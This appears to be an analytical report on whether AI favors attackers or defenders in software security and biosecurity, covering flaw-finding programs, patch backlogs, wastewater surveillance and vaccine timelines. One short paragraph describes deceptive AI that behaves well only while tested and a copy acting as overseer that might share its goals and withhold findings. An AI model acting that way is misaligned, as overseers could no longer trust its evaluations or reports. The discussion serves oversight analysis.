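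Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of breaching a system when neither side uses AI. In Bono's formula, if AI doubles the strength of attacks and triples the strength of defense, the chance falls to about 14 percent. If the defender has to divide the same effort among ten systems and can't share what it learns between them, the chance rises to about 29 percent for each system, higher than when neither side had AI. Equal AI can therefore favor defense or attack, depending on how well defenders share information. A company can share information across its own systems, but it needs data from other companies to spot a wider campaign. Bono expects companies to invest too little in sharing this data, because each benefits whether or not it contributes.

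### Attacks without a finite list

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, and their software model doesn't carry over well to biosecurity, which has no finite list of weaknesses. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable protein model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed by a somewhat weaker model. It adds that near a limit on performance, where defenders can no longer count on having better AI, the outcome may depend on whether the technology favors attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that suggests offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

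However, defenders can protect buildings, which are finite in number, instead of countering an unlimited range of possible pathogens one by one. An air filter works against many airborne pathogens, even before anyone has identified them. If enough buildings had good filters, defenders might get the kind of saturation that favors them in the software model. The number of filters people install would then limit the defense, much as patching limits the value of finding flaws.

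Deceptive AI is harder to fit into the model. An overseer can write a long list of tests, but an AI that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. A copy of the suspect AI might be a knowledgeable overseer, since it would probably think of the same tricks, but it might also have the same unintended goals and not report what it finds.

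## Cyber defense: finding flaws and fixing them

AI already finds software flaws about as well as the best human researchers, so cyber defense offers early evidence of what defenders can do with expert-level tools. A ceiling would hold defenders back if they mainly lack AI that can find more flaws, but much less if they mainly lack the capacity for remediation, which means verifying a flaw, writing the fix and installing it on the affected machines. Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that remediation is the main constraint, although better AI could speed up parts of that work too.

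### The steps from discovery to an installed fix

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Its public dashboard shows how many findings have reached each step toward a fix (Anthropic, 2026). The table gives the counts for 2 November 2026, with a rough judgment of where better AI would help.

| Step | Findings that reached it | Would better AI speed it up? |
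|---|---|---|
| A model reports a possible flaw | 37,966 | Yes, but this step is already fast |
| Outside experts try to reproduce it | 6,376 | Yes, a lot |
| Maintainers receive a report | 5,087 | Somewhat |
| Maintainers reply | 3,635 | Only a little |
| Maintainers release a fix | 629 | Yes for writing and testing, less for approval |
| Users install the fix | Unknown | Partly |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, so these steps aren't a strict sequence. The first number is much less reliable than the others. It includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anyone checked it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Outside experts have reviewed only about a sixth of the total and confirmed 94.2 percent of those findings. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step".

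A fix doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that organizations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

Slow installation limits how much AI can speed up the whole process. Suppose a flaw waits 20 days for review, maintainers take 14 days to write a patch, and an organization takes 43 days to install it, for a total of 77 days. Human-level AI that made review and patch-writing ten times faster would cut the total to about 46 days, and superhuman AI that made both instantaneous would cut it only to 43.

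Installing a patch takes time because organizations have to find every affected machine, check that the patch won't break anything, and schedule downtime. Human-level AI could do much of the searching and checking, but a hospital would still be unwilling to shut down a scanner in the middle of the day.

The share of open flaws that are old can make a backlog look worse than it is, because it leaves out the flaws already fixed. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports a share of 86 to 97 percent at 1,293 companies. But a company that learns of ten flaws a month, fixes nine within the month and never fixes the tenth would have 60 open flaws after five years, and 57 of them (95 percent) would be over 90 days old.

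### Project Glasswing and its critics

Project Glasswing gave about 50 initial partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic didn't yet consider safe to release to the public. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic concluded that software security was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than by how fast they could find them.

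Anthropic's experience with open-source software supported this. It had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Anthropic also gave two less worrying reasons for the low number: many of the reports were recent, and it was probably missing some fixes that maintainers had released without announcing them.

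The backlog has grown since then. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). By November, the number of flaws without a patch had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460, even though the share with one had doubled from 6 to 12 percent.

The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), researcher Patrick Garrity points out that Anthropic had marked only 217 of its 37,966 findings as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Garrity also counted 442 publicly recorded flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited.

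Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these numbers against the dashboard and found them accurate but partly misleading. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, but maintainers have released fixes for 629. Both numbers also leave out the partners' private work, such as any flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own software and quietly patches.

The fix rate also depends on the denominator. Dividing 217 fixes by 37,966 findings gives 0.6 percent, but most of those findings are suspicions that no person has checked and no maintainer has seen. Dividing 629 fixes by the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic has reported gives 12 percent, which is still low. That figure doesn't cover the partners' 10,000 serious flaws, because nobody has published how many of those have been fixed. Both companies have a commercial interest here, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck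 sells data about flaws.

Anthropic labels findings as duplicates when two of its own turn out to be the same flaw. The label's roughly 1,650 uses are therefore not evidence that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, although Garrity interprets them that way.

Rediscovery does seem to be increasing, though. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives it as a reason to shorten the time maintainers have before Anthropic publishes a flaw. From January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, down from 90. Anthropic will allow more time for flaws in critical infrastructure and flaws that require a change to a technical standard, which take longer to fix.

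VulnCheck's criticism is strongest on the burden that reports place on maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were of low severity, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Claude also tends to overstate the severity of flaws. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which it rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

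False alarms and inflated ratings are failures of AI capability that slow down fixes, so the two limits aren't fully separate. But good human researchers can tell a real flaw from a harmless bug, so AI at a human-level ceiling should be able to as well.

In October, Anthropic started offering to send open-source projects findings that no person has reviewed. By then it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service is for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*. Projects that are overwhelmed by such reports would gain little from it.

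### How Mozilla kept up

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had much more success with the same model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. Across all its releases that month, it fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

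*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the system Mozilla's engineers built to find and fix flaws in the browser. The model has to write and run a test that triggers each suspected flaw, which weeds out most speculative reports. The system also removes duplicates and tracks each flaw until a fix ships. Every flaw still needed human attention, and more than 100 people contributed code.

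Mozilla had several advantages over a volunteer project. It employs engineers who know the code, it could tell them to put other work aside, and it decides when to release a new version. Firefox can also update itself, so most users don't have to do anything to get the fixes.

Better AI mattered too. Mozilla had first tried models such as GPT-4, which produced too many false alarms to be practical. A later collaboration using Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla also improved its methods, so the model explains only part of the increase from 22 to 271. But the increase suggests that an organization with enough engineers can make good use of a more capable model.

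Other organizations that own their code also seem to fix flaws quickly. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. In November it said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). An "issue" could be anything from a serious flaw to a carelessly chosen setting, so this number isn't comparable with the 629 open-source fixes.

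Mozilla also found that a good design can make many individual patches unnecessary. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, by tampering with certain shared objects. Mozilla locked those objects by default instead of fixing each case. Its engineers read the AI's logs and saw that the AI had tried this route many times and failed.

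### Recorded and exploited flaws in 2026

The number of publicly recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had a slightly lower count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searches.

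The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent. As the total grows, that can still mean more exploited flaws, since 1.4 percent of 48,150 is about 670 and 1.4 percent of 100,222 is about 1,400. But some counts of actual exploitation have risen more slowly. Google's researchers found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. All of these figures miss undetected attacks.

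Attackers don't seem to favor the flaws that AI finds. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 such flaws that VulnCheck knew of in the first half of the year, or 1.3 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Garrity takes this as evidence that frontier models are currently more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day the flaws were published fell from about 29 percent in 2025 to 23 percent.

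Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to flaws that already had patches. They think attackers may be using AI to study patches and public descriptions of these flaws, because this is easier than finding new ones. These attacks work only against organizations that haven't installed the patch, so finding more flaws would do little to stop them.

Defenders also have less time to install patches. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Pogorelec reported that Rapid7 found most exploitation begins within a week. The two companies' findings probably differ because they count different sets of flaws. Even 80 days is shorter than the 87 days that organizations typically take to install patches in the Moody's study.

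### AI agents in attack-and-defense contests

Statistics on real attacks can't separate the skill of AI from the habits of the organizations that use it. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested attack and defense under the same conditions, in 23 contests on the training platform Hack The Box. *Certifying Ghosts* later described these contests.

In each contest, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. They had 15 minutes to protect their own machine and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The 23 contests produced 46 team results.

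| Outcome | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 28.3% |
| Defender detected a flaw | 60.9% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no intruder got in | 15.2% |

Once defenders had to keep services running, their success rate was 4.3 percentage points lower than the attackers'. But 23 contests are too few to show which side is ahead, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 13.6-point advantage for defenders to a 22.3-point advantage for attackers.

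Defenders often lost points because they changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke something that had been working. A competent human administrator would usually avoid this mistake, so avoiding it doesn't require superhuman AI.

Defending agents started with full control of their machine, while attacking agents had only a network address. The 15-minute limit may have been too short for attacks with several stages, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. The two lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the agent software, and the paper encourages defenders to adopt such software.

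The contests also left out most of what slows down real defenders. The defending agents knew which machine to protect, had permission to change it and didn't have to wait for approval.

### Why small and poorly funded organizations lag

Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone wrote *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* about organizations that fall behind on security. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and only 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

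Murphy and Stone suggest that this neglect may have been a fairly reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers were scarce and had more attractive targets, so most small companies escaped notice.

AI makes it riskier for a small company to count on being unprofitable to attack. Suppose an attack takes $10,000 worth of skilled labor and brings in $4,000 on average, so no sensible criminal would attempt it. If AI reduces the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even though the company's defenses haven't changed. A human-level ceiling wouldn't prevent this, because expert-level AI could supply the labor just as cheaply.

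Larger organizations can be slow too. In March 2017 the credit bureau Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used for its websites. Its staff patched most systems within days but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole the records of about 148 million Americans.

The WannaCry attack, also in 2017, affected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

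Both disasters could have been prevented without better AI. Equifax needed a complete list of its software, which ordinary programs can maintain automatically. Years before the attack, an internal audit had recommended better records and automatic patching, but managers hadn't carried out the recommendations. Human-level AI could have found the forgotten application, but someone would have had to give it access and act on what it found.

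Small organizations get some of their security from their suppliers. A company whose website runs on Google's servers benefits from Google's security team, and its employees' phones get updates from Apple. But many organizations also have custom software and unusual combinations of equipment that no supplier looks after. For those systems, the most useful AI may be one that a person without security training can safely leave in charge of routine updates.

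### What superhuman AI might add

AI can already write many of the fixes. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Security* drafts patches for business customers. Anthropic says such models can also rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent some of the most common kinds of flaw.

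Superhuman AI might write patches so reliable that nobody needed to check them, which would remove much of the delay. But owners would first need a reason to trust the patches, such as years of good results or thorough tests, and expert-level AI could write those tests too. A patch too clever for any expert to follow would also be harder to review.

Formal verification gives a stronger reason for trust, but until recently it took a lot of expert labor. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work.

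At the same rate, a program with 20 million lines would take about 46,000 person-years. Human experts could not feasibly do that much work, but AI might, even with a ceiling on its quality. If 10,000 copies of an expert-level AI each did a year's work in 20 hours, they would finish in about four days.

The real time would be longer, perhaps much longer. The developers of seL4 designed it to be easy to verify, and the difficulty of a proof probably grows faster than the length of the program. Someone would also have to specify what a program as complicated as a browser should do in every situation. Superhuman AI might be better at noticing what a specification leaves out, and might find short proofs where experts would need long ones.

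Unlike most defenses, a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't become weaker when attackers become smarter. If that specification is right and the hardware works as the proof assumes, even a superhuman attacker can't make the program violate the specification. Defenders could therefore use human-level AI to build protections that would still hold if someone broke the ceiling or governments lifted it. But verified code wouldn't stop an employee from giving a password to a criminal.

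Superhuman AI could also matter if software contains flaws that no human expert could find. Mozilla doubts that it will reveal entirely new kinds of flaw. An elite human researcher could have found every flaw that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, and Mozilla argues that software like Firefox has a finite number of flaws because people designed it in parts they could understand. If so, expert-level AI could eventually find nearly all of them.

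This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model with roughly human skill would tend to find flaws that humans can find. If Firefox contained flaws that take more than human skill to find, Mythos Preview and Mozilla would probably both have missed them. Under a human-level ceiling, such flaws would stay in the software, but most attackers wouldn't find them either while the ceiling held.

Mozilla also warns that as AI writes more software, it may become too complex for people to understand, and flaws could then multiply faster than anyone can find them. A human-level ceiling would reduce this danger but not remove it. Expert-level AI could still write far more code than people could read, but other AIs of the same level should usually be able to understand it, whereas they might not understand code written by a superhuman AI.

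## Biological defense: detection, protection and countermeasures

Biological defense depends heavily on money and physical work, and smarter AI would speed up only some of it. Somebody has to manufacture and deliver every vaccine dose and air filter, whereas a developer can copy a software fix to millions of machines for almost nothing. A human-level ceiling would hurt defenders most if attackers could make a disease that no human expert knows how to treat.

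### Why biology seems to favor attackers

The statement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity comes from one 2025 study by Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. According to Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), the study compares attackers and defenders in five respects.

| Respect | Who has the advantage | Reason |
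|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attackers | Pathogens multiply exponentially, while vaccines need testing, approval and production |
| Cost | Attackers | An attack might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but preparing for one costs billions |
| Range of threats | Attackers | Defenders face more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible variants |
| Tolerance for failure | Attackers | Attackers can try again, but one missed pathogen could cause a catastrophe |
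| Resources | Defenders | Governments and companies have more money, better laboratories and open access to science |

The four-to-one ratio is only a count, and the study doesn't focus on AI, so it doesn't show whether equal AI on both sides would reduce or worsen the imbalance. Some of the attackers' advantages also depend on which defenses people have already built. A missed pathogen causes a catastrophe only if it keeps spreading, and an outbreak shrinks when its reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) is below 1. The range of possible pathogens matters less for protections such as air filters. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* quotes Amodei, who also sees an asymmetry in biology but thinks new technology could conceivably shift it toward defense.

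### How sequencing finds an unknown pathogen

Biosurveillance is continuous monitoring for disease outbreaks. Most American programs look for particular pathogens with PCR, a method that copies a stretch of genetic material chosen in advance. Adalja, Cicero and colleagues (2026) point out in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* that PCR is fast and very sensitive but can't find a pathogen nobody has thought to look for. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample, so in principle it can find anything.

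SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* explains how a network called CASPER does this with sewage. SecureBio is a Massachusetts nonprofit that works on disease detection and tests AI models for biological risks. Its partners collect wastewater, usually every week, and a laboratory extracts the genetic material. A sequencing machine then reads about a billion pairs of short fragments per sample. Software compares these sequences with databases and raises an alert if any match a known dangerous pathogen.

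A second program searches for signs of genetic engineering, such as a read that joins pieces from different organisms. When it flags a read, another program reconstructs the surrounding sequence from overlapping reads so a reviewer can see where it came from. CASPER has found an engineered virus this way, which was harmless and came from vaccine research at one of the monitored sites.

A new natural virus with no close relatives in the databases might escape both checks. An AI model that has learned what sewage normally contains could flag such a virus as unusual. *METAGENE-1* (2025) presents such a model, trained on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs (the letters of the genetic code) from wastewater in several American cities. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* describes a possible longer chain of AI tools. An anomaly detector would pick a few hundred odd sequences out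 of billions, a second model would predict the shapes of the proteins they encode, and an AI agent would investigate. If one of the proteins looked like the one that influenza viruses use to enter cells, the agent would call in a human expert.

Human viruses are hard to find in sewage because it is full of bacteria, many of which live in the pipes. Even after laboratories filter samples to concentrate the viruses, fewer than 0.6 percent of sequencing reads may come from viruses, according to *Sequencing the wastewater virome*, and most of those viruses infect bacteria or plants. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, reports that human viruses make up roughly one in 10,000 of CASPER's sequences.

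If one person in 1,000 has Covid-19, McLaren estimates that finding the virus in city sewage takes about $1,000 of sequencing. Finding it in airplane wastewater takes about $75, because human viruses were typically 13 times as concentrated there. But McLaren's team compared only one airport with one treatment plant over 11 days. An airplane sample also contains waste from far fewer people, so it could more easily miss a rare infection.

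Coverage is still small. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 CASPER samples from 27 sites in nine states. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4 percent of the US population. The network could detect an outbreak that started elsewhere only after it reached one of the areas these sites serve.

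According to SecureBio (2026), CASPER's best result so far is detecting measles in the sewage of more than a million people when only one of them was known to have it. It has since detected measles about 21 more times. Nobody yet knows how many cases it missed in that period, so these detections don't show how reliably it would find the next case.

### What a more sensitive detector gains

Suppose a new virus spreads in a city of a million people and the number infected doubles every three days, as in the early spread of Covid-19. The current system can detect the virus once 1,000 people have it, and results arrive 14 days after sampling. A detector ten times as sensitive would need only 100 infected people, so it would catch the virus log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doubling times sooner, or about ten days.

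| Detector | Infected when the city takes the sample | Infected when the result arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Current sensitivity, 14-day wait | 1,000 | About 25,000 |
| Ten times as sensitive, 14-day wait | 100 | About 2,500 |
| Current sensitivity, 3-day wait | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Ten times as sensitive, 3-day wait | 100 | 200 |

A faster result is thus worth slightly more here than a tenfold improvement in sensitivity. SecureBio is now trying to cut its waiting time from 14 days to three, with $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation. It expects most of the improvement to come from better sample transport, laboratory automation and data processing, with little need for new research. By March 2026, the network's fastest detection had taken seven days from sample to warning. SecureBio also evaluates OpenAI's models, but says that a separate team does this and that the grant places no limits on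 that work.

For a disease that spreads slowly and silently, sensitivity matters more. If cases doubled every 30 days, a tenfold improvement in sensitivity would gain 100 days, while shorter waiting times would still gain only 11.

AI could supply some of the extra sensitivity. If today's software needs ten matching reads to raise an alarm, an AI that could reliably identify a virus from one would be ten times as sensitive. No AI could do better with the same data, because it can't detect a virus that left no reads. Even if samples average three reads from a virus, about 5 percent of them will have none by chance.

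Ten times as much sequencing would also bring the same improvement without better AI, and on McLaren's figures it would cost about $10,000 per sample. Nasal swabs are another possibility. SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* estimates that sequencing pooled swabs from people in public places would be 10 to 100 times as sensitive as sequencing wastewater, which would gain another 10 to 20 days in the example. That estimate comes from modeling, and strangers have to agree to take part in a swab program. SecureBio's program in Boston had collected over 16,000 swabs by March.

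Existing models can do much of the analysis that needs an expert. SecureBio gives frontier models suspicious reads, a search tool and a set of criteria, which has cut its human reviewers' work by about 80 percent. A superhuman system might recognize a dangerous protein unlike anything in the databases. But reviewers could often manage without that ability, because a strange sequence that becomes twice as common every three days deserves attention even if nobody can tell what it does.

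### Paying for a warning and acting on it

In April 2026 RAND published *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results of ten exercises on how the US government might respond to an AI-generated virus. The 119 participants included senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases the virus and it causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants ranked better biosurveillance and early warning as the most urgent capability to develop.

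Their other recommendations depended on questions they couldn't settle. They disagreed about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Although an exercise like this shows what informed people would want in a crisis, it can't test whether the systems they asked for would have stopped the virus.

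American funding for genomic surveillance has meanwhile fallen. Adalja and colleagues report that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent about $360 million a year on it from 2020 to 2025, enough for 1,500 sites covering about 45 percent of the population. Most of that money came from temporary emergency funds. The CDC received $155 million in 2026, and the president's budget request for 2027 is $70 million. The Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reported in May that the national wastewater program would run out of money unless Congress acted.

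A system designed to find unknown pathogens need not cost more than the old one did. Grimm proposes $80 million a year for collecting and sequencing samples:

- $44 million would pay for nasal swabs from travelers at 20 airports, which Grimm expects would detect a new respiratory pathogen before it had infected 0.015 percent of air travelers.
- $10 million would pay for airplane wastewater from six airports, with detection before 0.04 percent of travelers were infected.
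- $26 million would pay for sequencing samples from sick patients who had tested negative for known diseases.

The detection figures come from simulations, so a real system might do worse. But a lack of money is clearly limiting detection now. SecureBio's laboratory can process more than 80 wastewater samples a week, but had been running well below that because of the price of sequencing supplies.

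A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Adalja and colleagues found that some airport programs don't routinely send their results to the nearest city. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) warns that officials who receive alarming data without a plan for using it may fail to act. Officials also have reason to hesitate, because a more sensitive detector may produce more false alarms, and a city that closed its schools over a false alarm would react more slowly to the next warning.

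Uganda did better in 2026 with an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease. According to Pandora Report's *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026), the country took six days to detect the outbreak, less than one day to notify the authorities and two days to complete its early response. This suggests that trained people can detect and respond to an outbreak quickly without superhuman tools. However, Ebola makes people visibly ill, so the outbreak did not test how quickly Uganda would detect a virus that spreads without symptoms.

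### Blocking transmission

Cleaner air, masks and isolation can slow an outbreak before a vaccine exists. Vitalik Buterin estimates that such protections could stop even measles. He bases this on a fourfold cut in transmission from better air, a threefold cut from fast testing, and a 1.5-fold cut from even a crude boost to the immune system. If these effects are independent, together they cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). This would lower a reproduction number of 6 to about 0.33, and the outbreak would quickly die out.

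Measles has a reproduction number of roughly 12 to 18 in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to between about 0.7 and 1, which is barely enough to stop the spread. Buterin puts the combined effect at perhaps 10- to 20-fold. A tenfold reduction would leave the number at 1.2 to 1.8, so measles would still spread unless many people were already immune.

These figures assume that the protections apply to all transmission. If half of it happens in homes without filters and among people who don't get tested, the reproduction number falls only to 3 + 3 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.2. With five days from one infection to the next, cases would still double about every three days.

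Better technology would do very little about this. Even if the protections worked perfectly wherever people had them, the half of transmission they didn't reach would keep the reproduction number at 3. Bringing it below 1 would require covering at least 88 percent of transmission with an 18-fold reduction, or 83 percent with perfect protection. A superhuman AI that invented a flawless air filter would therefore reduce the coverage needed by only about five percentage points, although it might also make filters cheap enough that more people bought them.

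Protections work better together if they have different gaps. If cleaner air, testing and immune support each miss half of transmission, but the gaps are unrelated, the reproduction number falls to about 2.1 instead of 3.2. A health agency with a limited budget might therefore do better to send tests to homes without filters than to give both to the same homes.

Buterin calls the argument speculative and presents the three separate reductions as rough illustrations, without supporting trials. A fourfold reduction from cleaner air is physically plausible in a shared room. The amount of virus in the air is roughly inversely proportional to the rate at which it is removed, so an office that replaces its air twice an hour would need filters or lamps equivalent to about six more air changes per hour. Existing equipment can achieve this, but it would do much less for two people talking face to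 face.

Results outside the laboratory have been more modest so far. Researchers in South Australia tested germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in four nursing homes in a randomized trial published in 2025. The main analysis found no clear reduction in respiratory infections, and a secondary analysis found about 12 percent fewer. A 12 percent cut in transmission would lower a reproduction number of 6 only to about 5.3. The trial doesn't rule out a fourfold effect if the air is cleaned everywhere people meet, but it suggests partial installation may achieve very little.

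Fast testing has a similar weakness. If a fifth of transmission happens before people get their results, testing can cut total transmission to a third only if about five in six infected people then isolate completely. A better test can shorten the wait, but paid sick leave might do more to help people who can't afford to miss work.

Installing the equipment would also take a long time. The United States has about 6 million commercial buildings. If 10,000 crews each fitted out one building per working day, they would need 600 working days, or well over two years, before starting on homes. Human-level AI could help by planning the work and designing cheaper equipment. In a world like Plan A's, with robot production growing quickly, robots might do much of the installation. Meanwhile, a government could stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers.

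Physical protection may be much harder against organisms that persist in soil, water or food. In its work on physical biodefense, RAND (2025) describes one such case, a "saturating" scenario that drew on discussions of mirror life. Buterin's estimate covers only airborne disease, and he says his arguments don't extend to mirror life.

### Tests, drugs and vaccines

Covid-19 showed that designing a vaccine takes only a small part of the time needed to develop it. Moderna and American government scientists settled on their design two days after China released the virus's genome. The vaccine was ready for public use 340 days later.

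| Stage of the Moderna vaccine, 2020 | Days | What superhuman AI might save |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 | Almost nothing |
| Making a first batch and preparing to test it | 63 | Some planning and quality checks |
| Early trials for safety and dose | 133 | Much of it, if regulators trusted its predictions |
| Large trial, up to the first results | 112 | Much of it, on the same condition |
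| Final data and regulatory review | 32 | Little more than human-level AI would |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened its development by less than 1 percent. The trials took more than two-thirds of the development time, partly because volunteers had to receive two doses four weeks apart and then encounter the virus in daily life. Superhuman AI could shorten the trials only if it could predict how human bodies would respond. Regulators would also have to trust the predictions, and would probably want to see many correct ones first. Governments could shorten trials without any new AI by preparing trial sites in advance or, for some diseases, deliberately infecting consenting volunteers.

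Scientists designed the vaccine so quickly because they had studied related coronaviruses for years. Other countermeasures were also quick to design but slow to deliver. A Berlin laboratory published a test for the virus within days of the genome's release, but faulty kits from the CDC then set American testing back by weeks. Pfizer's antiviral drug Paxlovid built on chemistry the company had begun during the 2003 SARS outbreak, yet it didn't reach patients until December 2021.

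Many governments and companies now share a goal, called the 100 Days Mission, of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be a great improvement, but if an unchecked outbreak doubled every three days, it could double about 33 times in that period. That is roughly a ten-billionfold increase, so the outbreak would run out of people to infect long before the vaccine was ready. Even if a vaccine took only 30 days, the outbreak could grow about a thousandfold first.

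The other defenses therefore have to slow an outbreak until vaccines are available. If filters, tests and isolation lowered the reproduction number to 1.2, with five days from one infection to the next, the outbreak would grow only about 40-fold in 100 days. An outbreak caught at 200 cases would reach about 8,000 in that time, while one caught at 25,000 would reach about a million. After that, factories would still have to produce billions of doses, and people would have to agree to take them.

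The surest way to save time in an outbreak is to do the slow steps before it starts. According to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*, a team at the University of Cambridge has developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. The team intends it to protect against whole families of viruses, starting with coronaviruses, even after they mutate. If such vaccines work, manufacturers could use the time under a ceiling to test and stockpile them years in advance. Existing AI designed this one, so a human-level ceiling shouldn't prevent others like it.

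### OpenAI's biodefense plan

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan that the company released in June, treats AI as one part of biological defense. It has five parts:

1. Give vetted defenders access to advanced models.
2. Speed up research on drugs, vaccines and other countermeasures.
3. Build earlier warning systems.
4. Improve diagnosis, preparedness and response, including clean air and respiratory protection.
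5. Measure how AI affects both the risks and the defenses.

The first part includes GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research that OpenAI introduced in April, and a separate route for government partners. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has a commercial interest in their use, but the plan makes fairly modest claims for them. It notes that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, materials, factories, hospitals and public trust. It asks governments to pay for testing and to strengthen manufacturing and delivery.

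Human experts already do most of the tasks the plan gives to AI, such as reviewing evidence, looking for unusual signals in data and planning for emergencies. A human-level ceiling would allow all of these, and AI could do them faster and for many more agencies than human experts can. The plan has no budget, deadlines or numerical targets, so it is hard to tell how much it will add. OpenAI proposes to test its tools in preparedness exercises and measure whether they make participants better prepared, which would be more informative than another test of what the models know. SecureBio reports that frontier models already outscore every human expert it has tested in the experts' own fields.

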